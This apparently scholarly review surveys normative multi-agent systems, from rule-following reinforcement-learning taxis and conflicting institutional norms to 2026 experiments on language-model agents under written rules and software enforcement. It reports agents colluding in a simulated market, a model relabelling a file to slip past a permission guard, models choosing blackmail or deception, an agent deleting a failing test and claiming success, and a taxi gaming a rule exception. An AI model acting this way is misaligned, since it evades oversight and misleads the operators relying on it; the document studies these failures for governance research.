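Because Q_V includes later violations, the agent can avoid an action that is legal now but leads to a violation. An earlier design by Neufeld and colleagues could not do this, because a supervisor only gave the agent a list of legal actions at each step. With that design, a taxi could legally enter a narrow street and then have to stop illegally.

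Makarova and Abbas offer stronger guarantees by having the agent learn how likely each action is to lead to each situation, then search for a way to finish its task without violating any norms. But Alcaraz points out that this approach may need too much memory in realistic settings and does not cover cases where norms conflict.

Alcaraz's own system, π-NoCCHIO, adds a debate about whether a norm applies, in which programs representing interested parties, such as a taxi company and the police, submit arguments. Suppose a taxi has stopped on the road to collect a customer. The company's program submits the argument that taxis are an exception to the ban on stopping. The police program counters that the exception fails because there is free parking within 40 metres. No other argument defeats this one, so the ban applies and the taxi receives a violation signal.

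In one of Alcaraz's examples, a trained taxi near a waiting customer has these estimates:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h to the parking space | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h to the parking space | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h to the parking space | 80 | 1 |

The agent discards the two actions that violate a norm and drives at 50. An agent that instead subtracted a penalty from the reward would stop on the road if the penalty were less than 40.

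Alcaraz tested the system with a taxi in a simulated town of ten by ten squares, with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. In the first test, the taxi learned to avoid violations after two million learning steps and earned a reward of 77 out of a possible 79. In another test, a simulated operator sometimes enforced the speed limit when an exception would have applied, and the taxi learned to comply.

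A third test compared the strict agent with one whose tolerance margin was 1. The tolerant agent committed one violation by taking a short cut across the pavement, and earned more than the strict agent, which stayed on the road. The algorithm applies the margin afresh at every step, so an agent with a margin of 1 can commit more than one violation per trip.

In one version of the town, the taxi lost nothing by waiting before it picked up a passenger. The rules excused speeding when a taxi had a passenger in the evening, because the passenger was then running late. The taxi put off the pickup until evening so that it could drive fast, and it earned the maximum reward without breaking a norm. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. Counting violations cannot detect it, because there are none, and the agent's estimates don't represent the purpose of the exception.

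These tests show that the method can work on a small problem with a few handwritten norms. They compare only the strict and tolerant versions of the system, so they do not show that either does better than an agent trained with ordinary penalties. The agent also learns about violations by committing them, and at least a tenth of its actions in training are random. This is harmless in a simulated town but would be unacceptable with a real taxi.

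Alcaraz recommends setting the discount factor γ to 1 for violations, so that distant ones count in full, but reports using 0.99 in the experiments. At 0.99, a violation 60 steps away, the length of a full run, counts about 55% as much as an immediate one. An agent could therefore make an unavoidable violation count less by postponing it.

After training, the designer can remove the arguing programs, which protects the private information of the company and the police. The taxi's norm model then consists of estimated violations for each action in each situation and contains no explicit rules. An operator can switch the status of a norm that the agent met in training, but a new norm requires more training. ν-BDI keeps its norms as explicit statements, and Meneguzzi and colleagues expect that an agent could move to a market with different payment rules without new plans.

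## Agents that belong to several institutions at once

An agent that can move between two markets can also be in both at once, as the remote buyers in MASFIT are. A seller on an online marketplace belongs to two institutions without choosing to, because both the marketplace's rules and data-protection law apply to its sales.

When an agent belongs to several institutions, one physical event can have several institutional effects. Suppose a software agent sells a camera and stores the buyer's name. The marketplace wants buyers' names for its fraud checks, while a data-protection regulator restricts who may see them.

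| | Marketplace | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's role | Seller | Data controller (whoever decides how personal data is used) |
| What the event counts as | A sale | Collection of personal data |
| New entry in the record | A duty to disclose the buyer's identity | A ban on disclosing it |

The agent's norm model has to keep each institution's norms separate. A single list that didn't record each norm's source would contain both a duty to disclose and a ban on disclosure, and the agent would not know which institution to ask for an exemption. The agent also can't infer its position in one institution from its position in another. If it closes its marketplace account, it stops being a seller but remains a data controller for as long as it holds a person's name.

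Some resources, such as an agent's bank balance, are shared across all the markets it trades in. A buyer with 4,000 euros that wins a 3,000-euro lot in each of two auctions may be within its credit limit in both and still be unable to pay for both lots. Neither institution's record shows the problem, so the agent has to notice it.

### Separate spaces in one environment

MANET, the extension of OCeAN mentioned earlier, builds this separation into the software. Tampitsikas, Bromuri and Schumacher describe it in a workshop volume edited by Cranefield and Noriega (2011), *Coordination, Organization, Institutions and Norms in Agent Systems*. All agents share a root space, which contains the physical laws of the system. Each institution is a space inside the root space, with its own norms, objects and participants. An event affects only the space in which it occurs.

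A space can contain another, but the inner space does not inherit the outer one's norms. An agent that goes from an auction house into one of its auctions therefore can't assume that the house rules still apply. In ANTE, contracts inherit default norms, so the agent would have to assume that the house rules do still apply.

In the paper's example, hospitals trade medicines, equipment and blood in Dutch auctions. A hospital's agent registers its interest in the auction house. When the registration deadline passes, the registration counts as taking the role of buyer in a new auction space, so the agent has one role in the auction house and another in the auction. If it leaves the auction while still owing payment, it incurs a fine of 200 credits.

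An agent in MANET must specify the space in which it attempts an act. An event elsewhere affects an institution only if the designer has written a counts-as rule that connects the two. The camera sale would need one such rule for the marketplace and another for the regulator. The norms and sanctions in a space are objects like any others, and agents can inspect them, so an agent could check what it would be agreeing to before it joined.

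Tampitsikas and colleagues intend agents to be able to break rules and be sanctioned for it. But their published rule lets an attempted act happen only if the agent has both the power and the permission to perform it. Read literally, this rule blocks every forbidden act. They also leave aside dependencies between spaces, so MANET keeps institutions separate but does not address conflicts between their norms.

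### Institutions that trigger events in one another

Cliffe, De Vos and Padget, in *Specifying and Reasoning About Multiple Institutions*, extend InstAL to institutions that affect one another. The combined state is a sequence

⟨S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ⟩

with one state for each institution. An institution can change another's state only if the other has given it the power to do so. There are three such powers:

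- pow(j, e) lets institution j bring about event e.
- initpow(j, f) lets institution j make fact f true.
- termpow(j, f) lets institution j make fact f false.

Their main example links a loan institution to an enforcement institution:

1. Bob borrows money, and the loan institution obliges him to repay it before he leaves. Borrowing also submits the loan to the enforcement institution as a contract.
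2. The enforcement institution accepts the contract, which gives the loan institution the power to report violations.
3. Bob leaves without paying. This counts as non-payment in the loan institution, and the non-payment counts as a breach of contract in the enforcement institution.
4. The breach creates a duty to sanction Bob.
5. An official fines him, and the fine counts as repayment in the loan institution.

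An agent that knew only the loan institution's rules would conclude that nothing more could happen to Bob after he left. Cliffe and colleagues searched that institution for histories with a loan that nobody ever repays and found one where Bob borrows and leaves. When they added the enforcement institution, they found no such history within the length they searched. This result depends on an official who always acts, because in their diagram of the combined model the fine is the only thing that can happen after Bob leaves.

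The diagram also shows two effects that the designers probably did not want and could easily miss if they read each institution's rules separately. First, when the official fines Bob, the enforcement institution records a failure to govern, even though the official has followed the rules exactly. The likely cause is that the fine counts as repayment, repayment dissolves the contract, and the contract's dissolution is the deadline for imposing the fine, all at the same instant. Second, if the official fines Bob while he is still there and has done nothing wrong, the institution records a violation, but the fine still pays off his loan.

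### Detecting a conflict

To see how an agent or designer might detect a conflict, let the two norms on the camera sale be

O disclose(S, B, P) ∘ {P ≥ 1000}, in force from 1 March

F disclose(S, B, P) ∘ {P < 10000}, in force from 1 June

where S is the agent that sells, B is the buyer and P is the price. The marketplace requires disclosure for sales of 1,000 euros or more. The regulator forbids it below 10,000 euros and makes an exception for larger sales because of money laundering. If the sale takes place on 10 June for 4,000 euros, the agent violates one norm by disclosing the name and the other by withholding it.

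One test comes from Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*. Two norms conflict if they meet all of these conditions:

- Some way of filling in the blanks makes them refer to the same agent, role and act.
- Some values satisfy the constraints of both.
- The periods in which they are in force overlap.

Prices from 1,000 up to 10,000 euros satisfy both sets of constraints, and both norms are in force from 1 June. But the marketplace's norm applies to sellers and the regulator's applies to data controllers, so the roles do not match and the test, applied literally, finds no conflict. To find it, someone must first specify in the program that a seller who stores names is a data controller.

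Acts need translating too, since a regulator is more likely to forbid "transferring personal data" than "disclosing a buyer's identity". Vasconcelos and colleagues follow counts-as rules from one act to another, and call a conflict found this way indirect. Independent institutions rarely share a vocabulary, so I expect most conflicts between them to be indirect.

*Normative Conflict Detection and Resolution in Cooperating Institutions* (Li, 2014) instead runs sequences of events through all the institutions and examines the resulting states. Before the camera sale, neither institution's state includes anything about the buyer. Afterwards, one state contains an obligation to disclose and the other contains no permission to disclose. Li calls this a strong conflict. In a weak conflict, one institution permits an act and another does not, so the agent can satisfy both by not performing the act.

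This method detects conflicts that arise only after a particular sequence of events, provided it examines that sequence. Because InstAL forbids any act that is not explicitly permitted, a designer who forgot to write a permission would get a report of an unintended conflict.

Li distinguishes three ways of combining institutions. Coordinated institutions govern the same agents but keep independent states. Interacting institutions also affect one another through rules in a separate "bridge" institution. Merged institutions become a single new one. Only merging would free the agent from keeping separate records, but a marketplace is very unlikely to merge with a regulator.

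### What each remedy does

Lawyers traditionally resolve conflicts between norms by preferring the one from the higher authority, the later one or the more specific one. If the regulator ranks above the marketplace, the agent withholds the buyer's name, which is probably right for the camera sale. But an agent that discarded the marketplace's norm altogether would also stop disclosing names on sales of 12,000 euros, where the norms do not conflict.

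Preferring the later norm also favours the regulator, whose rule dates from June. If the marketplace reissued the same terms in July, they would prevail instead, although nobody had decided that they should. The preference makes sense within one institution, where a later rule usually shows that the rule-maker has changed its mind. The dates mean much less when the rules come from independent bodies.

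Specificity cannot resolve the conflict between these norms because neither price range contains the other. If the marketplace's rule covered only sales between 1,000 and 5,000 euros, it would be the more specific norm and the agent would disclose. A marketplace could then avoid the regulator's norms by writing narrower rules, so specificity is also a poor way to resolve conflicts between institutions.

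Vasconcelos and colleagues keep both norms and narrow the scope of one. They add the opposite of the other norm's constraint, so the marketplace's norm becomes

O disclose(S, B, P) ∘ {P ≥ 1000, ¬(P < 10000)}

which applies only from 10,000 euros upwards. If the other norm has several constraints, this produces several narrowed versions, one for each constraint. The table shows what the different remedies imply for three sales.

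| Remedy | 500 euros | 4,000 euros | 12,000 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Forbidden | Required and forbidden | Required |
| Discard the marketplace's norm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Optional |
| Narrow the marketplace's norm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Required |
| Narrow the regulator's norm | Forbidden | Required | Required |

Narrowing a norm removes only its overlap with the other, so it preserves more of the two norms than discarding one does. It doesn't settle which norm to narrow, and that is the only question in the camera case.

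All of these remedies can take place inside the agent's norm model without affecting the institutions. The marketplace's record still contains the duty to disclose. If the agent hasn't disclosed by the deadline, the marketplace will register a violation, however carefully the agent reasoned about setting the duty aside.

Li's remedy is for designers to revise the lower-ranked institution's rules before any agents arrive. They give a learning program each conflict as an example of something that must not happen, and the program searches for a minimal revision that prevents it. For the camera, the program could raise the marketplace's threshold to 10,000 euros, so that the record would never contain the conflicting duty. But if the camera sale were the only example, an exemption for cameras might work just as well, so somebody should review the revision before the marketplace adopts it.

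The method also requires ranking the institutions, but not their individual norms. Li objects to giving every norm its own priority value, because someone has to assign the values with incomplete knowledge and without knowing what norms will come later. Ranking two institutions is easier than ranking hundreds of norms, but it may be too crude, since a regulator could reasonably take precedence on privacy and the marketplace on delivery times.

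When many norms conflict at once, discarding one may resolve several conflicts. Li reports that Oren and colleagues compared ways for an agent to choose which norms to drop. The agent complied with more norms when it kept the largest conflict-free set than when it dropped norms at random. But counting norms, like ν-BDI's formula, gives every norm equal weight. In *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, Joyce (2025) aims instead to keep the most important and relevant norms.

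### Which authority does a group follow?

In the cases so far, the agent knows that both institutions have authority over it. A newcomer to a group may instead face several bodies that claim to set the rules, while the members recognize only one. The newcomer has to identify that body, and ranking norms does not solve this problem.

*Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) studies the case of several institutions using generative agents, whose decisions come from a large language model. It builds on Hadfield and Weingast's theory that a group keeps order because its members punish the same behaviour. A chief or a court helps by announcing what is punishable. If everyone else punishes according to one chief's announcements, a member has nothing to gain by following another chief's.

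The experiment takes place in Skymeadow, an imaginary farming community with five crops. At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announce which fruit to harvest. The established villagers follow fixed programs and criticise anyone who harvests the wrong fruit. A newcomer, told only to "be a good citizen", has to work out whether to obey a chieftain and, if so, which one.

With the normative module, the newcomer also considers whether the community and each chieftain would criticise each possible action. The module keeps a weight for every chieftain and lowers it when the chieftain's judgement differs from the community's. If each mismatch halved the weight, for example, a chieftain who disagreed with the community three times would have an eighth of the influence of one who always agreed. The newcomer then chooses actions that the trusted chieftain would approve.

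Sarkar and colleagues compared this newcomer with one without the module after each had settled into stable behaviour, which took four to eight rounds.

| Situation | With the module | Without the module |
|---|---|---|
| One chieftain, whom the villagers ignore | Almost never obeys when there are five villagers, but often obeys when there is only one | Often obeys, even when criticised |
| Several chieftains, one of whom all the villagers follow | At least 90 per cent of harvests match that chieftain's choice | Often fails to settle on that chieftain's choice, especially with few villagers |

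They consider the newcomer's obedience reasonable when there is only one villager, because a single person is weak evidence of what a community thinks.

The results suggest that asking explicitly about authority helps, but the test was small and easy. The researchers ran each trial only three times, and the villagers always agreed with one another, which real groups often don't. Sarkar and colleagues claim that the module raises average welfare, but they measured only which fruit the newcomer picked. They told the agents that the community did better when everyone harvested the same crop, but did not model that benefit. The experiments used GPT-4, and much stronger models have appeared since, so a newcomer without the module might now do better.

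In more recent work with language models, *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) found that whether a forbidden transfer went through could depend on which authority's record of permissions the enforcing software checked.

The module learns whom the group obeys, which may not be who has the right to give orders. If every seller on the marketplace ignored the regulator and complained about anyone who withheld a buyer's name, a newcomer with the module would learn to ignore the regulator too. It would have learned the sellers' norms correctly, but the regulator could still fine it. The chieftains in Skymeadow also compete over a single question, whereas the camera seller is subject to two authorities at once and has to recognise both.

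### Which conflicts an agent can settle alone

An agent can resolve a conflict by itself if some course of action satisfies both norms. The camera seller could have refused all sales between 1,000 and 10,000 euros, because the conflict arises only once there is a buyer to identify. To foresee the conflict, it would have to simulate the sale in both institutions before agreeing to it, much as a ν-BDI agent simulates its plans. An agent can also resolve a conflict if the institutions have already agreed how, for instance if the marketplace's terms give data-protection law precedence over them.

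If the sale has already gone through and the terms don't cover the conflict, the agent can only choose which norm to violate. It should probably withhold the name and explain why, since it can disclose the name later but can't undo the disclosure. Its owner may want to make that choice, since the owner will pay any fine.

An institution must decide to remove the conflict. The marketplace could grant an exemption, or the regulator could permit the disclosure. In Cliffe and colleagues' model, the regulator cannot delete the marketplace's obligation, because the power to end another institution's facts covers only matters such as whether a loan exists. The marketplace could instead give the regulator the power to trigger an "exemption" event and add a rule that this event ends the duty to disclose.

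In both of Li's real cases, an agent belongs to more than one institution. Facebook's Irish subsidiary was subject to European privacy law, which allowed it to send data abroad only with adequate protection, and to American surveillance law, which required its cooperation. The Irish regulator ruled, controversially, that sharing the data did not break European law. In the second case, Britain announced in 2011 that it would reduce the hours that foreign students could work, while some university studentships required a minimum number of teaching hours. A student caught between the two had to give up the studentship or break the visa conditions, unless the university or the government changed its rules.

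## How language-model agents hold and follow institutional norms

A language model can read a market's rulebook in ordinary prose, so nobody has to translate the rules into a formal language before an agent can use them. This saves much of the work earlier systems required, but it makes the agent's norm model harder to locate. A norm can affect the agent through its training, its instructions, or a record outside the model that software consults and enforces.

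### Three places for a norm

Suppose a restaurant company has an agent that buys fish, and any purchase above 500 euros needs a manager's approval. The company could train the model on examples of the rule, write the rule into the agent's instructions, or store the limit in a database that the bidding software checks before sending a bid.

| | Training | Instructions | External record |
|---|---|---|---|
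| What activates the norm | A situation that resembles those in training | The text is in view and the model judges that it applies | Software finds that the rule's conditions hold |
| How to update it | Train the model again | Edit the text | Change the entry |
| How to inspect it | Test the model's behaviour | Read the text, which does not show how the model interprets it | Read the entry and the log |
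| How it gets lost | Later training, or a situation unlike those in training | The text drops out of what the model can read | Somebody deletes the entry, or an action bypasses the software |

Training suits norms that hold almost everywhere, such as not disclosing customers' identity numbers. It is less suitable for a 500-euro limit that applies in one company and may change next week. It is also hard to know what a model has learned. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that learned a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agents still ran to the right-hand end and ignored the coin. Similarly, a buying agent that learned from cases where the manager always approved could learn to send a request without waiting for the answer.

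Instructions are quick to change and anyone can read them, but the model may not follow them. Software can enforce a rule from an external record even if the agent has no information about the rule, but such an agent may plan purchases that the software will block. A company can avoid this by putting the purchasing limit in both the instructions and the record, but must then keep both copies up to date.

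### Collusion in a simulated market

In January 2026, a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, compared a norm in the instructions with one in an external record. It used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms sold two goods over many rounds, and could raise their profits if each sold only one of the goods and left the other to its rival. Lin and colleagues had found in 2024 that firms run by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 divided such a market without being told to.

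The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the firms simply maximised profit. In the second, their instructions also contained a written ban on collusion, which the paper calls a constitution. The third used a governance graph, a public file that lists the standings a firm can have and the permitted moves between them:

Active → Warning → Fined → Suspended

A program called the Oracle looks for signs of market division in the published quantities and opens a case when it finds them. A second program, the Controller, changes the firm's standing if the graph allows it, and logs the reason. The two programs derive from AMELI's managers and governors, but they mainly enforce norms after a violation, whereas AMELI blocks messages. A firm can choose any quantities and be penalized for them later, unless a suspension forces its output to zero.

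Fines take 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200 dollars. A firm that competes properly for two rounds earns a credit, which it can use to lower its next fine by one level. In every round both firms read a notice with their standing, the penalties and advice on how to recover. The design aims to satisfy

p × S ≥ Δπ

where p is the chance that the evidence triggers a sanction, S is the expected loss from the sanction and Δπ is the extra profit from dividing the market. A buyer weighing a fourth lot of hake against a 300-euro fine makes the same comparison.

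The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against itself and each of the others, making six pairings. Each pairing played 15 runs per condition, for a total of 90 runs per condition. A score from 0 to 4 measured how far the firms specialised and how concentrated the output of each good became, relative to the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own output.

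| | No governance | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (score 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with a score of 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The graph lowered the mean score in all six pairings. Under the written ban, the score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. Some of this may be chance, since there were 15 runs each.

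Reading the rules was not enough to make the firms under the graph comply. The institution issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs included at least one sanction or other enforcement action. In those runs, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round.

The main weakness is that the collusion score measures the same two things the Oracle checks for, specialisation and concentration. The firms clearly moved away from what the institution punished, but they could have colluded in another way. If both firms had cut their output of both goods by half, prices would have risen and the score would not have changed. Lower profits suggest this did not happen on a large scale, but fines explain part of the fall.

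The comparison with the written ban is also uneven. Firms under the graph received fresh advice every round as well as fines, while firms under the ban got one fixed text, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the sanctions and the advice. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had also tuned the fines and credits in pilot runs. They point out that a market with two firms is a narrow test and that firms might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds.

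### When a written rule was enough

Written rules did much better in Abdullah X's August 2026 study, the first from a research programme called POLIS. In it, a planning agent at a company called Alpha holds a confidential file and needs a specialist to work on it. A specialist at another company, Beta, would do the job better, but the agent may not send the file there without approval or authorised removal of its sensitive content. The agent gets 10 points for sending the file to Beta, or 9 if it has approval. It gets between 10 and 2 for using Alpha's own specialist, depending on how much pressure the experiment applies.

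The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Each condition had 384 episodes.

| Condition | Forbidden transfers | Jobs completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 332 |
| Brief written rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed written rule and the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Software guard that checks the file's current permission | 22 | 358 |
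| Software guard that checks the original permission | 0 | 367 |

The detailed rule specified that summarising, translating or relabelling a file does not lift the restriction, and that the agent should use an internal route or ask for approval. No agent under this rule attempted a forbidden transfer. In 51 episodes under the stricter guard, agents did attempt one. The guard blocked every attempt, and in 44 of those episodes the agent then finished the job properly. Neither condition had any violations, but if the guard had failed, files would have been lost in the second condition.

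All 22 failures of the weaker guard occurred in scenarios where relabelling a file could change its current permission. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18. In one episode it noted that the current policy blocked the more valuable route, relabelled the file and sent it to Beta. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also made forbidden transfers under this guard, in 25 per cent of its episodes in a follow-up with only high-conflict cases. With the detailed written rule, none of the three models in the follow-up made any forbidden transfers.

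Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the difference between this result and the one from the Cournot market. Sending a file to Beta is a single act that the rule describes exactly, and the agent loses one point by taking the lawful alternative. Collusion is a pattern over many rounds, so no single choice of quantity amounts to it, and a firm gives up profit in every round it competes. A written rule may well be enough when the model can easily recognise the forbidden act and has another good way to do its job.

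Telling agents about a limit can also lead some to request more than they need. In a second POLIS experiment, four agents shared 100 units of computing power, and software capped each request at 30. When the agents could see the cap, some that needed less asked for exactly 30. Self-interested agents did this in 7 of 256 decisions, compared with none when the cap was hidden. Agents with the goal of maximising everyone's welfare did it in 16, compared with 2. Adding a sentence that asked agents to request only what they needed reduced the count to zero in both groups.

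### Recognising a norm and obeying it

An agent can follow an instruction only if it can tell when the instruction applies. The models of 2026 can do this in simple cases. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a standing rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then unrelated work, and then a request that would break the rule. The models were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi-K2.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.1. None broke the rule in 189 sessions while it stayed in the model's context. But each session tested one rule that plainly covered the request, and an agent in a real company has to pick the relevant rule out of many.

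A model can also recognise a violation and commit it anyway. Pierucci and colleagues cite simulations with models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1, in which models chose blackmail or deception when it helped them reach a goal. Some acknowledged that they were violating a policy.

These experiments measure whether agents comply with norms, which is what an operator mostly cares about. None of them asked a model to choose between several candidate norms, or to judge whether someone else's conduct broke a rule. A buyer that has to decide whether a seller is late must make that kind of judgment, and compliance rates are poor evidence that it can.

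### How a written norm fades

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When a long task fills the context, the software running the model replaces older messages with a summary, a process known as compaction. The summary usually keeps the state of the task but may leave out a rule that nobody has mentioned for a while.

After one compaction, Chen's models broke the rule in 30 per cent of sessions. The rate was 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 and zero for GLM-5.1. The violations almost certainly happened because the rule was missing from the summary. In the five models whose summaries a judge checked, no session broke the rule when the summary kept it, but 38 per cent did when the summary dropped it. When Chen deleted the rule from a summary by hand, GLM-5.1 broke it 60 per cent of the time, and putting it back stopped the violations.

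After compaction, violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a spending limit or a requirement to write in English, but by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models are trained to refuse many requests that would break general safety norms, so they can keep following those norms even when the wording disappears. An operator who tested only general safety norms would greatly underestimate the effect of compaction.

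The rule's place in the context also matters. In a smaller test with company rules, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, a block of instructions that the software preserves word for word. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was in the agent's stored memory and 33 when it was in a document the agent had retrieved.

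Whether an agent breaks the rule depends on both the model that writes the summary and the model that acts on it, though Chen argues that only the first matters. Summaries by GLM-5.1 led to few violations whichever model read them, which supports Chen. But with summaries by DeepSeek, DeepSeek broke the rule in 93 per cent of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 33 per cent.

The 30 per cent figure also reflects deliberately harsh compaction. The violation rate was 7 per cent with 300-word summaries and 28 per cent with 15-word ones. However, rules also get lost in more realistic tasks. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) follows coding agents with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their files,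 but the rules existed only in the context. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an agent that deleted ten emails without the user's approval after a summary dropped the requirement to ask.

Chen's remedy is to copy the rule back into the context after every compaction. This takes about 47 tokens (short words or parts of words) and brought violations back to zero in the main test.

### Constraint drift and a rule that changes midway

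Copying a rule back helps only if it is still the right rule. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses "constraint drift" for the wider problem of rules losing their force as work passes between agents, tools and memory. A summary may omit a rule, or permission to read a file may turn into permission to edit it. Private data may leak through messages between agents even though the final answer shows none of it. The log may not show why an agent had permission to act. An agent may also weaken a rule to succeed, for instance by deleting a failing test and reporting that all tests pass.

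Suppose the restaurant company uses two agents, a planner that decides what to buy and a buyer that bids at the auction. The manager changes the approval limit while they are working.

| Time | Event | Limit in force | Limit the buyer has | Limit the planner has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.00 | The planner asks the buyer for 40 kg of hake and passes on the limit | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 10.00 | The manager lowers the limit and tells the planner | 300 | 500 | 300 |
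| 10.10 | Compaction drops the limit from the planner's context | 300 | 500 | None |
| 10.20 | The buyer wins a lot for 420 euros without approval | 300 | 500 | None |

The buyer's rule was out of date because nobody passed on the change, while the planner's rule had faded from its context. Chen's remedy would have kept the limit of 300 in the planner's context, but it would also have kept the old limit of 500 in the buyer's. By 10.20 it is too late to correct the mistake inside the company, because the winning bid counts as a purchase and the company owes the market 420 euros.

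Li and colleagues propose storing each important rule outside the agents as a signed entry with a version number, a scope, a priority and an expiry date. Before any critical action, software checks that the agent is working from the current rules, that it has the authority to act and that the action satisfies every rule. At 10.20 the first check would fail, because the buyer's reference to the rules dates from 9.00. The buyer would then fetch the current rules, find that spending 420 euros needs approval and ask the manager, but in a falling-price auction somebody else might take the lot in the meantime.

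As printed, the first check is too strict. The reference is a fingerprint of both the rules and the log of all earlier decisions, and the log changes with every decision. So any agent's action would make every other agent's reference out of date, even if no rule had changed. Comparing only the version of the rules would avoid this.

Li and colleagues tested part of this idea on 4,979 recorded multi-agent tasks from healthcare, finance, law and business. Filtering final answers reduced the share of tasks that leaked private data in those answers from 27.2 to 2.9 per cent, but 68.8 per cent still leaked it through shared memory or messages between agents. Checking those channels as well reduced that figure to 4.6 per cent.

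These figures are a good argument against checking only the final answer. They are weaker evidence of drift, since they do not show that the agents ever followed a privacy rule and then stopped following it. The software also edited old recordings, so nobody knows how the agents would have reacted to missing information. Li and colleagues did not test the checks on authority or the handling of changing rules.

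### What the surrounding system contributes

If software enforces a norm, changing the agents' language model should not affect it. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) tested this in a simulated mining settlement where agents have duties such as drawing water and hauling ore. A ledger checks every attempted act against the state of the world, then accepts it or refuses it with a reason.

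They left the ledger alone and interfered with the agents in several ways.

| Change to the agents | Effect on what they did |
|---|---|
| Removing the filter on what they remember | Accepted acts fell from about 17 a week to about 6 |
| Stopping and restarting them in the middle of a task | Work resumed 20 simulated minutes later |
| Replacing them with DeepSeek V4 Flash | Accepted acts in a quiet week rose from 16–18 to 321–429 |
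| Giving them false information from a source they trusted | About 900 futile attempts per run |

Throughout, the settlement kept a single accepted history, and the ledger rejected every invalid attempt with a reason. Agents could recover their duties from the ledger after a restart. The ledger never accepted the same piece of work twice. It also never accepted a false claim that a duty was complete, but this is weak evidence that it would reject one, because all 2,581 completion claims the language model made were true.

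Agents responded differently to refusals. When another agent had reserved something they needed, the original agents tried to get it about 41 times per run, while DeepSeek tried between one and three times. The ledger rejected all 5,455 attempts based on false information, so its record stayed correct. Agents that believed the information still wasted much of their week, while those that distrusted the source lost nothing.

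The system around the agents can also cause errors. In a separate set of experiments, a tribunal decided who had sabotaged the mine. It blamed an innocent party in 44 of 107 cases without a rule for tracking where evidence came from, and in 4 with the rule. It is not clear that better agents would have prevented these mistakes.

One could object that it is no surprise the ledger kept these properties, because its designers built it to have them. Marsden and colleagues reply that engineers also design databases to stay consistent and still need to test whether they do so under load. That is fair, but they acknowledge that this test was mild in one important respect, because no agent had a reason to look for a way round the ledger. The weaker POLIS guard also worked exactly as designed, and DeepSeek V3.2 got past it by relabelling files. Each of these conditions also had only three runs, all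 in one simulated world.

### What exists and what is only a proposal

*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) proposes the most ambitious of the 2026 designs, which also has the least support. It starts from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's claim that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue collective goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Ruan divides each function into four to get sixteen institutions, including courts, legislatures and education, and thinks a society of agents on the open internet will need them.

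Ruan uses the list to assess OpenClaw, software that people use to run their own agents online, and the services around it. These services include Moltbook, a social network with more than 770,000 registered agents, of which about 12 per cent were active in the period researchers studied. At most 19 per cent of 64 yes-or-no items were present, and no institution coordinated with any other.

The score is informative only if agents need what Parsons thought people need. One of the sixteen institutions is "kinship and socialization", and it isn't clear what a market of buying agents would lose without it. Ruan points to a leak of 1.5 million access tokens and to 1,184 malicious add-ons as symptoms of missing institutions, but ordinary security failures could explain both. Ruan also accepts that hostile agents will treat institutions as obstacles, and presents the sixteen as a specification for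 designers rather than a prediction that agents will comply.

| Work | Built and measured | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | A graph with fines in a two-firm market | The same graph for auctions and online forums; training on its sanctions |
| Abdullah X | Written rules and guards in small simulated tasks | Tests with real tools; separate tests of wording and enforcement |
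| Li and colleagues | Redaction and logging on recorded tasks | Signed rules, limits on delegated authority, training within the rules |
| Marsden and colleagues | A ledger that holds while the agents change | Changing the ledger and the agents at the same time |
| Ruan | An assessment of existing services | The sixteen institutions |

Even the results in the measured column are narrower than the papers' titles suggest. In the POLIS delegation tests, only the planning agent makes decisions, so the tests give no evidence about how several agents would behave together.

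### Vague text and incomplete formulas

Many norms, like the procurement law behind Compranet, are too open to interpretation for software to apply. Li and colleagues give the example of "be careful with this data", which no program can check. They propose formalising a norm only when it determines whether a critical action may go ahead, and leaving the rest to written policy and human judgement. Somebody still has to decide which actions are critical, and vague norms can also govern some of those actions.

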